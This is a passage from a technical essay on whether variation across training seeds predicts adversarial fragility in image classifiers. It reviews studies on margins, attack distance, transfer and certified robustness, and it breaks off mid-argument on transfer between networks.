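A nonlinear network could behave differently if its margin has small random ripples. Suppose that each run adds a ripple $a \sin(2\pi x/\lambda + \varphi)$ to a smooth function that all runs share, and that the seed determines only the phase φ. The standard deviation of the margin over runs is then $\sigma = a/\sqrt{2}$, and the typical (root-mean-square) slope of the ripple is

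$$\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\,\sigma$$

Doubling the height of the ripple doubles both the spread and the ripple's slope. If the ripples account for most of the total slope and have the same wavelength λ everywhere, σ/g is nearly constant and instability predicts fragility well, but it stops doing so if most of the slope comes from the part that all runs share.

Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model several times to classify points on a plane, changing only the seed. The models had similar accuracy, but each had small patches of the wrong label inside regions where it should have been confident. The patches moved unpredictably from one run to the next. A point in such a region is close to a patch in most runs, which makes it fragile, and inside one in a few runs, which makes it unstable. Hamman and colleagues say that ordinary neural networks are usually smoother, so the effect may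 be much weaker in an image classifier.

A more general argument comes from research on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is an altered version of an input that gets a different outcome, such as the closest version of a rejected loan application that the model would accept. Finding one is mathematically the same problem as finding an adversarial example. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) looked for counterfactuals that would still work after retraining.

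They split the network into its last layer, with weights $w$, and the features $h(x)$ that this layer receives. Suppose that near some input, moving the input by one unit moves the features by at most $K$ units. The slope of the output $w \cdot h(x)$ is then at most $K\|w\|$. If retraining changes the last layer by $\Delta w$, the slope changes by at most $K\|\Delta w\|$. A small $K$ therefore limits both how steep the function is in one run and how much its slope can differ between runs. Their theorem is a version of this result for predicted probabilities, with an extra factor that depends on confidence.

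The theorem gives some reason to expect σ and g to be related, but it does not prove that they are. It covers only retraining of the last layer. It bounds the change in slope but not the change in the prediction, since $\Delta w \cdot h(x)$ can be large even when $K$ is small. It also gives only an upper bound, so a region with a large $K$ may still be stable.

Black and colleagues tested the idea on six tabular datasets, training 100 networks on each from different initial weights. Of the counterfactuals they found with a standard gradient attack, between 9% and 94% failed on the other networks, depending on the dataset. After a further search for stable points nearby, the failure rate fell to between 0% and 16%. But to save computing time, this second search used a simplified objective that rewards high predicted probabilities along the line from zero to the candidate. The new counterfactuals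 were also 1.6 to 5.6 times as far from the original inputs. The experiment shows that we can find stable points, but not whether a gentler slope or greater confidence made them stable.

### Directions that the training data never use

According to a rival explanation, much of the fragility lies in directions that have no effect on ordinary predictions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie in a flat subspace of the full input space. For example, the data could be images in which certain combinations of pixel values are always zero.

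Gradient descent changes a hidden neuron's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If every training input lies in a subspace, every change does too, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value throughout training. That part has no effect on the network's output for inputs inside the subspace, but it can affect the output when an attacker moves an input outside it.

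Consider a linear classifier that receives one useful number and 1,000 others that are zero in all the data. Training gives the useful number a weight of 3, while the other weights keep their random starting values of 0.5 or −0.5. For an input whose useful number is 0.5, the margin is 1.5 in every run, so the run-to-run variance is zero. The attack distance would be 1.5/3 = 0.5 if the other weights were zero, but they increase the gradient's length from 3 to $\sqrt{9 + 250} \approx 16.1$, which reduces the distance to 1.5/16.1 ≈ 0.093.

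The best attack changes the useful number by 0.017 and each of the others by 0.003. The same change lowers the margin of a second run, trained from new starting weights, only from 1.5 to about 1.45. The two runs agree perfectly on the original input but disagree on the slightly changed one, so a researcher who looked only at clean inputs would not find the fragility, however many times they retrained the model.

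For the two-layer network, let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, $\ell$ the number that the data leave unused, $m$ the number of hidden neurons and $k$ the number that are active for a given input. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the neurons are active and the data occupy only a tenth of the dimensions, this is about 0.47, however large $d$ is. A typical input's length grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so when $d$ is large, the perturbation needed is small relative to the input.

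They also prove that a long enough perturbation along the same direction can flip the prediction for any input in the subspace. The length their proof requires is proportional to the network's output for that input. On this account, inputs with small margins therefore still have short attack distances, but σ has no additional link to attack distance, because the leftover weights make the function steeper without changing clean predictions in any run.

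The second theorem applies only when there are many more unused dimensions than neurons. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their proof technique. Real images also only approximately satisfy the assumption about the data. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions capture 95% of the variance, but the remaining dimensions still have some variance, so training adjusts the weights in those directions somewhat.

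Experiments suggest that the mechanism also applies outside the theorem's setting. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to a 32-dimensional subspace. Giving the first layer smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks that left the subspace, but barely changed their robustness to attacks within it.

In the other experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel. Copying adds no information, but it creates a huge number of directions in which the training pictures never vary, because copies of a pixel are always equal. Accuracy stayed the same, while gradients and vulnerability grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of input values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, networks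 may return to gradients like those they had before training.

Leftover starting weights are unlikely to explain all adversarial examples. $L_2$ regularization, a common penalty on large weights, multiplies them by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With typical values of $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the leftover weights would halve about every 14,000 steps. Many image classifiers train with this penalty for longer than that and are still easy to attack.

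### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Clean predictions can be stable even when almost every input is fragile. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared attacks with random noise. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes in three datasets and used two existing networks for ImageNet. Whenever an attack succeeded on an image, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to several times as large as the attack's perturbation.

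| Test images | Attack succeeded | Noise up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns give the share of attackable images whose label changed under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations. The first three rows are medians over pairs of classes.

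The CIFAR-10 networks were 95.8% accurate. Two such networks, each wrong on 4.2% of the pictures, can disagree on at most 8.4% of them. Yet attacks succeeded on about 90%, so two runs must agree on the labels of most of the fragile pictures. Small margins may explain which inputs are the most fragile, but they can't explain why nearly all inputs are fragile to some degree.

Geometry explains why noise is so much weaker than an attack. Suppose a flat boundary passes at distance ε from an input with $n$ dimensions. Sutton and colleagues prove that random noise of length up to δ crosses it with probability at most

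$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture and noise ten times as long as the attack, this limit is about one in ten million per try. In practice, 2,000 tries changed the prediction for 40.6% of the attackable pictures, so real networks were far more sensitive to noise than this simple model allows. Their boundaries may be curved, or the attacks may not have found the shortest route across them. If the shortest route were half as long as the attack, the limit would rise to about 1%.

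Noise of length $r$ in a random direction typically moves the margin by about $rg/\sqrt{n}$, while an attack of the same length moves it by $rg$. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the attack moves the margin about 55 times as far. With $g = 10$, an attack of length 0.2 reduces a margin of 2 to zero, while random noise of that length typically moves it by 0.04.

Neither retraining nor adding noise to an input targets the worst direction, so an input can be stable under both and still be fragile. But noise produces a spread proportional to g, so enough of it can reveal where the function is steep, even though it rarely flips a label. Hamman and colleagues' method of sampling an input's neighbours works this way. Retraining changes the function and leaves the input fixed, and nothing in the geometry makes the resulting spread proportional to g.

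## Are high-variance inputs easier to attack?

High-variance inputs are probably easier to attack on average, because a small logit margin makes an input both unstable across training runs and fragile. It is harder to tell whether run-to-run variance helps predict fragility once the margin is known. Several studies of image classifiers are relevant, but none cleanly compares run-to-run variance with attack distance.

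### Ensemble agreement and attack distance

The closest comparison comes from Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*. They wanted to separate typical images from outliers, and they scored every image in five ways. Four of the scores matter here:

- Attack distance is the $L_2$ length of the smallest perturbation that their attack could find. The attack searches for the shortest route to another label and has no fixed budget.
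- Ensemble agreement compares the predictions of every pair of networks in an ensemble, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and averages the results.
- Confidence is the highest class probability, averaged over the ensemble.
- Holdout retraining takes a trained network, fine-tunes it on a separate set of images with a smaller learning rate, and measures how far its prediction moves.

They calculated the correlations between these scores on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and described them as strong overall. On the three smaller datasets, attack distance correlated very strongly with holdout retraining. On ImageNet, it correlated most strongly with ensemble agreement and confidence. They reasoned that an attack moves the image towards the decision boundary, while retraining moves the boundary relative to the image, so both depend on the distance between the image and the boundary.

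Carlini and colleagues conclude that stability under retraining "may be used as an approximation" of attack distance, but by retraining they mean fine-tuning an existing network. They advise against training the second network from scratch because the randomness of training made the rankings of images unstable. They were trying to remove the variation that run-to-run variance measures, so their conclusion is not direct evidence about whether high-variance inputs are easier to attack.

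The study compared only two networks per image, and a variance estimated from two runs has a relative standard error of about 140%. Rankings based on it would be unstable even if the true variances differed greatly, so the study's difficulty with training from scratch doesn't show that run-to-run variance is useless for ranking images.

Ensemble agreement is closer to run-to-run variance, but the paper gives two accounts of its ensembles. The main text describes networks of different sizes trained on different subsets of the data, while the appendix says that the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had different random initial weights. The ImageNet ensemble consisted of eleven public networks with different designs, so their disagreement reflects much more than differences in random seed.

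Confidence could also explain the result. Agreement and confidence had the highest correlation of any pair of scores. When the networks disagree on an image, they are usually also unsure about it, and Carlini and colleagues didn't test whether agreement still predicts attack distance among images with equal confidence.

One exception to the pattern is the digit "1" in MNIST. Networks were extremely confident about it, but a short perturbation was enough to change its label. Attack distance is roughly the margin divided by the slope, so a digit with a large margin and a short attack distance must lie where the network's output is steep, which confidence doesn't measure.

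Carlini and colleagues also found training images that lay close to a decision boundary even though the ensemble confidently agreed on them. In Fashion-MNIST, these included shirts that look like dresses and sneakers that look like boots. They call such images memorised exceptions, because a network can only become confident about them by memorising their labels. Every run trains on the same labels, so every run memorises them. A study that used training images would therefore find many inputs that are both stable and fragile, and it would probably underestimate how strongly variance and fragility are related in new images.

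### A link through prediction depth

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) measured both consistency across training runs and an estimate of attack distance, but related each to a third quantity, prediction depth, which is the number of layers a network needs before its answer is effectively settled.

To find an image's prediction depth, the researchers took a vote at each layer among the labels of the 30 training images whose internal representations were most similar to the image's. The prediction depth is the first layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. A typical picture of a small garden bird has a low prediction depth, while the votes for a blurred or unusual one may not consistently match the final answer until the last layers.

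To compare prediction depth with consistency, they trained 25 copies of an 18-layer ResNet on each of four datasets, changing only the seed. They measured prediction depth in one copy and consistency across the other 24. Consistency is the share of copies that gave the most common label, or one minus the flip rate. Images that settled early in the first copy got nearly the same label from all the others, and consistency fell as depth increased. In a larger experiment with 250 copies, each trained on a random 90% of the data, depth set a lower limit on consistency. Images that settled early were always consistent, but those that settled late could be either.

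To compare prediction depth with margins, they trained 25 copies of VGG16, another standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and averaged each test image's results over the copies. Prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin (the gap between the two highest logits) and −0.69 with the input margin, an estimate of attack distance.

They did not run an attack to get the input margin. They divided the gap between two logits by the length of its gradient and took the smallest result over all the other classes:

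$$\gamma \approx \min_{j \neq i} \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\|\nabla_x (z_i - z_j)\|}$$

Here $i$ is the predicted class. This is the first-order formula μ/g for a single network, so it can be far off where the slope changes quickly.

It is tempting to conclude that images with inconsistent labels must also have small input margins, since both go with a large prediction depth. But correlations don't chain in this way. Suppose the correlation between depth and consistency were −0.7. (Baldock and colleagues describe this relationship with plots, so the figure is only an illustration.) If A and B have correlations $a$ and $b$ with a third quantity, their correlation with each other can be anywhere in the range

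$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Correlations of −0.69 and −0.7 with a shared third measure allow the correlation between consistency and input margin to be anywhere from −0.03 to 1.00. Consistent images could therefore have much larger input margins than inconsistent ones, or consistency and input margin could be unrelated.

A strong positive correlation is more plausible than none, because small logit margins should reduce both consistency and input margin. Baldock and colleagues trained 25 seeds for every combination of dataset and design, enough to calculate the missing correlation directly. But their networks were trained without augmentation and reached only 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is weak by current standards, so they probably left more images close to a decision boundary than a good modern network would.

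### Vulnerability scores from a single network

Much of the work on vulnerable inputs uses the output of a single network, without retraining it. The main purpose of this work is to improve adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs perturbed to raise its loss. If some training images are more vulnerable than others, treating them differently may help.

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, define one image as more vulnerable than another if the network gives its correct class a lower probability. They multiply two numbers to get an image's weight in training. One rises as the probability $p$ of the correct class falls:

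$$S = \alpha\, e^{-\gamma p}$$

where α and γ are constants that the researcher chooses. The other measures how much an attack changes the network's predicted probabilities.

This definition assumes that low confidence makes an image fragile, so it can't serve as evidence for that claim. The evidence offered for the assumption comes from earlier results for whole classes. An ordinary network correctly classified about 89% of the cats and 96% of the ships in CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, a network of the same design withstood attacks on 17% of cats and 59% of ships. Cats were both harder to classify and more vulnerable, but comparing classes doesn't show which individual cats are easy to attack.

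Two earlier scores are closer to attack distance. One counts the steps an attack needs to change the label, and the other uses the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and the most probable wrong class after an attack. The step count has only a few possible values and can depend on where the attack starts.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, use two scores to decide how large a perturbation each training image should get. The first is the difference between the probability of the correct class and the highest probability of any other class. They call the second a standard deviation, and a reader could easily mistake it for the spread across training runs. It is calculated across the classes in one network's prediction for one image:

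$$d_{\mathrm{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C} \sum_{k=1}^{C} (p_k - p_y)^2}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, which takes the place of the usual mean.

A low score indicates a vulnerable image. If a network with ten classes gives the correct one 91% and each of the others 1%, the score is 0.85. If it gives the correct class 19% and each of the others 9%, the score is 0.09. Run-to-run variance, by contrast, tends to be low for the first kind of prediction and higher for the second. Citing this paper as evidence that a high standard deviation makes an image vulnerable would therefore get both the quantity and the direction wrong.

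The score is also odd for confident mistakes. If the network assigns 100% probability to a wrong class, the image scores 0.32, so it counts as less vulnerable than the correctly classified image that scored 0.09.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian support their approach with a theorem stating that if one image has a higher loss than another, a gradient-based attack of a given size raises the first image's loss by more. This can't be true of every network, because the increase also depends on how steeply the logit margin changes with the input. With two classes, a small attack raises the loss at a rate of $(1-p)\,g$, where p is the probability given to the correct class and g is the slope of the logit margin. An image with p = 0.6 and g = 1 has a higher loss than one with p = 0.9 and g = 10, but its loss rises at a rate of 0.4, compared with 1 for the other image. The theorem therefore requires slopes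 to be similar across images, which we can't assume when asking whether anything besides the margin predicts fragility.

Both papers report that their scores improve adversarial training. This is weak evidence that the scores measure attack distance, since a change in weights or budgets could help for other reasons.

Raina and Gales (2023) tested confidence more directly in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*. Using three networks of different designs, they measured the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted label of each image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They called an image attackable if an $L_\infty$ perturbation below 0.05 was enough, and robust if it took more than 0.39. For each network, they then trained a small detector to recognise attackable images from the network's internal representation of them. They tested the detectors on new images and on a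 fourth network that was not used in training.

The detectors identified the attackable and robust images better than confidence did, and Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is "an inadequate proxy" for distance to the decision boundary. Their result suggests that images differ in fragility for reasons that confidence doesn't capture, and that some of these reasons also apply to a network of another design. If fragility depended only on confidence, a detector with access to hundreds of internal features would have added little. But they compared the detectors only with confidence, not with the logit margin or the spread across seeds, either of which might have done better.

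### Which ImageNet pictures are easy to perturb?

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues studied differences between images on a much larger scale in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They used seven networks, ranging from AlexNet to two newer vision transformers, and kept only the 19,025 ImageNet images that all seven classified correctly. They then ran three attacks on every image, changing each pixel by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

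The study measured transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made for one network works against another. For each picture, it recorded how often the adversarial examples transferred and the size of the smallest perturbation that transferred. That size isn't quite the attack distance, since an attacker with access to the target network could usually succeed with a smaller perturbation.

The table shows how these results correlated with the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest. A ratio near 1 means the network was almost undecided between two classes.

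| Attack | Number of transfers | Smallest perturbation, $L_2$ | Smallest perturbation, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.58 | −0.64 | −0.58 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.57 | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.42 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many small steps that raise the network's loss, keeping the total perturbation within a fixed budget. MI-FGSM does the same with momentum accumulated from earlier steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches directly for a small perturbation. Inputs that were close calls needed smaller perturbations under all three attacks. One minus the highest probability worked about as well as the ratio, and its correlations with perturbation size were between −0.54 and −0.63.

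Correlations of −0.66 and −0.54 mean that a straight-line relationship with the ratio accounts for about 44% and 29% of the variation in perturbation size, respectively. That leaves more than half for other causes, such as differences in slope. Closeness might account for more than these figures suggest, because Ozbulak and colleagues had removed every picture that any of the seven networks got wrong. These were probably the closest calls, and removing the extremes of a range usually weakens a correlation.

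They also divided the pictures into 9,615 "fragile" ones, whose label changed in at least one network when they added random noise or altered the contrast, and 9,410 "hard" ones. They then made adversarial examples for ResNet-50 with PGD and tested them on DenseNet-121. The examples made from fragile pictures fooled DenseNet-121 44% of the time, compared with 14% for those made from hard pictures. When they made the examples on the smaller of two vision transformers and tested them on the larger, the figures were 59% and 30%.

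Part of this gap doesn't depend on the direction the attack chooses. Gaussian noise alone changed DenseNet-121's label for about 6% of all the pictures. These pictures are all in the fragile group by definition and make up about 12% of it. The rest of the gap suggests that pictures sensitive to random noise are also more sensitive to chosen perturbations, which we should expect because both effects depend on the margin and the slope. Hamman and colleagues also found correlations between their noise-based stability score and consistency across fine-tuned models. Together, these findings make a link between run-to-run variance and fragility more plausible, but neither study measured both on the same inputs.

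### How a correlation could mislead

A finding that high-variance inputs have short attack distances might not show that retraining reveals anything about fragility. The most serious problem is that low confidence can produce both high variance and short attack distances. In the table below, the logit margin has the same standard deviation across runs (σ = 1) and the same slope (g = 10) for every input, and only the mean margin differs.

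| Mean logit margin | Probability of the correct class | Standard deviation of the probability | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.6 |

(The standard deviations use the approximation $p(1-p)\,\sigma$.) Among these inputs, those with higher variance in the probability have shorter attack distances, with a rank correlation of −1. But the variance of the networks' scores is the same for every input, so the correlation comes entirely from differences in the mean margin.

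Misclassified inputs are another source of error. Robust accuracy, a common measure, is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of stable inputs and 20% of unstable ones, and an attack succeeds on half of the correctly classified inputs in both groups. Robust accuracy is then 49.5% for the stable inputs and 40% for the unstable ones. The difference comes entirely from mistakes the network made before the attack.

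Misclassified inputs can also distort the result in the opposite direction. Baldock and colleagues found images that look so much like another class that nearly every run gives them the same wrong label. These images have low variance, but a researcher using robust accuracy would count them all as successfully attacked.

If an input's margin varies a lot between runs, leaving out the runs that misclassify it makes it look harder to attack than it is, because the remaining runs are the ones where its margin happened to be larger. A signed distance avoids this. When a run classifies the input correctly, the distance is the length of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. When the run misclassifies the input, the distance is minus the length of the smallest perturbation that corrects it. If the margin is linear in the input, the average signed distance over runs is μ/g, with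 no bias from the choice of runs.

The results also depend on the perturbation budget. If an attack succeeds on every input at a given budget, there is no variation in success to explain, and if it succeeds on 98%, the result depends on the few inputs that survive. At a budget of 0.5, inputs with attack distances of 0.05 and 0.4 both count as successes. The attack may also work differently at different budgets. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), attacks on ordinary networks start to rely mainly on non-robust features above a certain perturbation size. These features are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Variance might therefore predict success at one budget and not at another.

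A weak attack can create a spurious correlation between variance and attack distance. An attack that follows the gradient of the loss can stall on very confident predictions, which may be why the networks that Cubuk and colleagues trained to be more confident seemed harder to attack. When an attack stalls, it overestimates the attack distance. Confidently classified inputs also have a low variance in probability, so stable inputs will look more robust than they are. Raina and Gales report that different attacks ranked images in almost the same order, which is reassuring, but attacks that all follow the loss gradient could share this weakness.

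Finally, a researcher could be misled by attacking one of the networks used to estimate the variance. Suppose four of five runs give an input a logit margin of 4, the fifth happens to give it a margin of 1, and the researcher attacks the fifth. With g = 10, the attack distance in that run is 0.1 instead of 0.4. The same run also raises the estimated variance of the probability from zero to 0.013, so the input looks both unstable and fragile because of a single run.

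A lucky run doesn't cancel this out. If the fifth run had a margin of 7, the attack distance would be 0.7, but the probability would rise only from 0.982 to 0.999, and the estimated variance would be about 0.00006. Low margins therefore produce both high variance and short attack distances, while high margins produce long distances and almost no variance. Over many inputs, this creates a correlation between high variance and short attack distance even if the underlying properties are unrelated. The variance of the logit margin doesn't have this problem when margins are distributed symmetrically, because either run would raise it from zero to 1.8.

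### What a sound test would look like

A researcher could avoid these problems with ordinary tools. They would first train, say, 60 networks that differ only in their seed, then randomly assign 50 to measuring variance and 10 to the attacks. All measurements should use test images, so that memorised labels don't interfere. For each image, the researcher would compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logit margin across the 50 networks, along with the variance of the predicted probability. The standard error of σ would be about 10% of its value.

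The researcher then measures each image's signed attack distance in each of the other ten networks and averages the results for that image. To measure each distance, the researcher runs several attacks, including at least one that doesn't follow the loss gradient, and uses the shortest successful perturbation. Using only one network would be risky, because *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) shows that the share of inputs with a proven robustness guarantee can differ widely between seeds. Ten networks may be enough, since *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, in an MNIST experiment with five seeds, distances varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed.

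Using the whole test set would also be better than using a small sample. When Ozbulak and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 images at random, the transfer rate between two networks varied by up to 12.5 percentage points across draws.

The analysis has two steps. The first is the rank correlation between σ and attack distance, which depends only on the order of the images. A negative value would mean that images with more variable margins are easier to attack. The second is the same correlation with the mean logit margin held fixed, known as a partial correlation:

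$$r_{\sigma d \cdot \mu} = \frac{r_{\sigma d} - r_{\sigma\mu}\, r_{d\mu}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{\sigma\mu}^2)(1-r_{d\mu}^2)}}$$

where $r_{\sigma d}$ is the rank correlation between σ and attack distance, and the other two are their correlations with μ.

Suppose the mean margin has a correlation of −0.8 with σ and 0.75 with attack distance. If the correlation between σ and attack distance is −0.6, the partial correlation controlling for the margin is zero, so the margin accounts for the whole correlation. If it is −0.7, the partial correlation is about −0.25, so the spread across runs adds some information beyond the margin. A reader needs the other two correlations to tell these cases apart, since −0.6 and −0.7 both look like strong evidence.

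With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a correlation near zero is only about 0.01, so even a trivial relationship would be statistically significant. The size of the correlation is therefore more informative than its p-value. Errors in measuring σ make the partial correlation look weaker than it is, while errors in measuring μ leave some of the margin's influence in it. As a check, the researcher could sort the images into narrow bands of mean margin and calculate the correlation within each band. This would also show whether the relationship holds for confident predictions or only for those with small margins.

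A partial correlation near zero would mean that the spread across runs does not help predict where a network's function is steep. A clearly negative correlation would support the idea that training adds random ripples to the function, making it both steeper and more variable between runs. The correlation could also be positive if the inputs whose margins vary most lie where the function is less steep.

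None of the studies above runs this test, and there may be no published study that does. Limited practical value is a more likely reason than lack of compute, since Jordan trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks for each training length. Someone who already has a trained network can attack it directly, which takes far less computing time than training 50 others and measures the fragility of the network in use. Run-to-run variance would be more useful where an attack is hard to define. Carlini and colleagues give the example of models that turn one sequence of words into another, where it is unclear what counts as a small change to the input or as a successful attack.

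## Do networks trained from different seeds share the same weak points?

Networks trained from different seeds are probably vulnerable on roughly the same images, though few experiments have checked this image by image. Whether the same perturbed image fools more than one of them depends largely on the size of the perturbation. A perturbation just large enough to fool one network rarely fools another, while a much larger one often does.

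The consistency of an image's attack distances across runs limits how well run-to-run variance could predict fragility. If those distances were unrelated from one run to the next, no property of the image could predict them.

### Is an image equally fragile in every run?

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues looked at this briefly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. The five-seed MNIST experiment mentioned earlier repeated this search, and distances again varied much less between seeds than between images. Paiton and colleagues show this for only one image, but because of this result they used one seed per network in their main CIFAR-10 experiments.

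This suggests that fragility depends largely on the image, but one image can't show that different runs rank images in the same order. If attack distances range from 0.5 to 2 and vary by about 0.1 between seeds, the most and least fragile images will keep their places in the ranking, but two images at 1.00 and 1.05 will often swap. Raina and Gales's detectors also worked on a network of a different design, which offers some further support.

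Le and Cao report an apparently opposite result in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST with different seeds and ran a verifier on the first 100 test images. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget changes the label, and certified robustness is the share of images for which it succeeds. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3% across the ten networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, compared with only 0.057 points for accuracy.

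Le and Cao also trained ten networks to detect frost in pictures of Mars. For each dataset, they split the 100 images in half and checked whether networks with many certified images in one half also had many in the other.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
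| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

On MNIST, some seeds produced networks that were easier to certify on nearly every image. If each image had passed or failed independently with a 54.3% chance, the standard deviation across seeds would have been about 5 points, but it was 28.9. Accuracy behaves differently. In Jordan's experiments, the seeds that did best on one set of images had almost no advantage on a second set.

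The Mars results are harder to interpret. At most budgets, the spread is close to what independent passes and failures would produce, so the seed may have had little effect on the network as a whole. But with ten networks, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.40 to 0.79.

### What a failed proof means

The contrast between 28.9 and 0.057 points exaggerates how much more robustness varies than accuracy does. Le and Cao stopped training each MNIST network once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, which left little room for accuracy to differ. The networks may have differed in training time instead. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients on test images grow as training continues, so a network that reached 99.4% early might have smaller gradients only because it trained for less time.

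A failed proof also doesn't mean that an attack exists. An image counted as certified only if the verifier finished the proof within five minutes. Le and Cao don't report how many failures were timeouts, but many probably were, because the pixel changes they allowed were so small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the MNIST limit of 0.007 is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an image, and attacks that small rarely fool even an ordinary MNIST network. The limit for the Mars images, 0.0009, is less than a quarter of one step, too small a change to store in an ordinary image file. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from how hard each network is to analyse rather than how easy it is to attack.

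Le and Cao warn that reported gains in certified robustness may be due to the choice of seed. They surveyed eleven papers that reported improvements of up to 9.85 points, none with a confidence interval, and the spread between seeds in their own experiments was larger than any of these improvements. The warning is sensible, but Le and Cao used ordinary training, while most of the surveyed papers use methods designed to make networks easier to certify. The spread between seeds could be much smaller with those methods.

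### The same order at different distances

Networks can rank images in the same order of robustness and still differ greatly in certified robustness at a given budget. Suppose the verifier can certify three images up to budgets of 0.0060, 0.0064 and 0.0068 in one run, and up to budgets 20% larger in another (0.0072, 0.0077 and 0.0082). At a budget of 0.007, the first run has a certified robustness of 0% and the second has 100%.

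The differences in Le and Cao's experiment may have been smaller than that. Mean certified robustness on MNIST fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as the budget rose from 0.006 to 0.008, so most images reached their limit within this narrow range. If the limits follow a normal distribution, both between images in one network and between networks, the published figures fit a standard deviation of about 0.0009 for each kind of variation. That is about 12% of the typical limit, but enough to produce a 29-point spread in the share of images that pass.

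It helps to split the attack distance of image $i$ in run $k$ into parts:

$$\log d_{ik} = a_i + b_k + c_{ik}$$

Here $a_i$ describes how robust the image is in a typical run, $b_k$ describes how robust the run is on a typical image, and $c_{ik}$ is the remainder. Changing $b_k$ multiplies every distance in a run by the same factor, so it can't change the order of the images. The order changes only if $c_{ik}$ is large compared with the differences in $a_i$ between images.

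Le and Cao's correlations between halves show that something like $b_k$ varies a lot on MNIST, but they show little about $c_{ik}$ because it mostly averages out over 50 images. Paiton and colleagues' single image suggests that the combined effect of $b_k$ and $c_{ik}$ is small. Neither study reports how well two runs agree on the ranking.

That agreement limits how well any property of the image can predict fragility. If the log distances in two runs have a correlation of $r$, no such property can have a correlation above $\sqrt{r}$ with the log distance in a single run. With $r = 0.64$, a perfect measure of $a_i$ would reach only 0.8. Averaging the log distances over ten runs would raise the limit to 0.97.

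### Does an attack on one run fool another?

Two networks can have the same attack distance for an image and still be weak in different directions. Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance $r$ in the direction that lowers the first network's margin fastest. If the gradients of the two networks' margins are at an angle θ to each other, the second network's margin falls by about $r g_2 \cos\theta$, where $g_2$ is its slope. The example therefore transfers if

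$$r \geq \frac{d_2}{\cos\theta}$$

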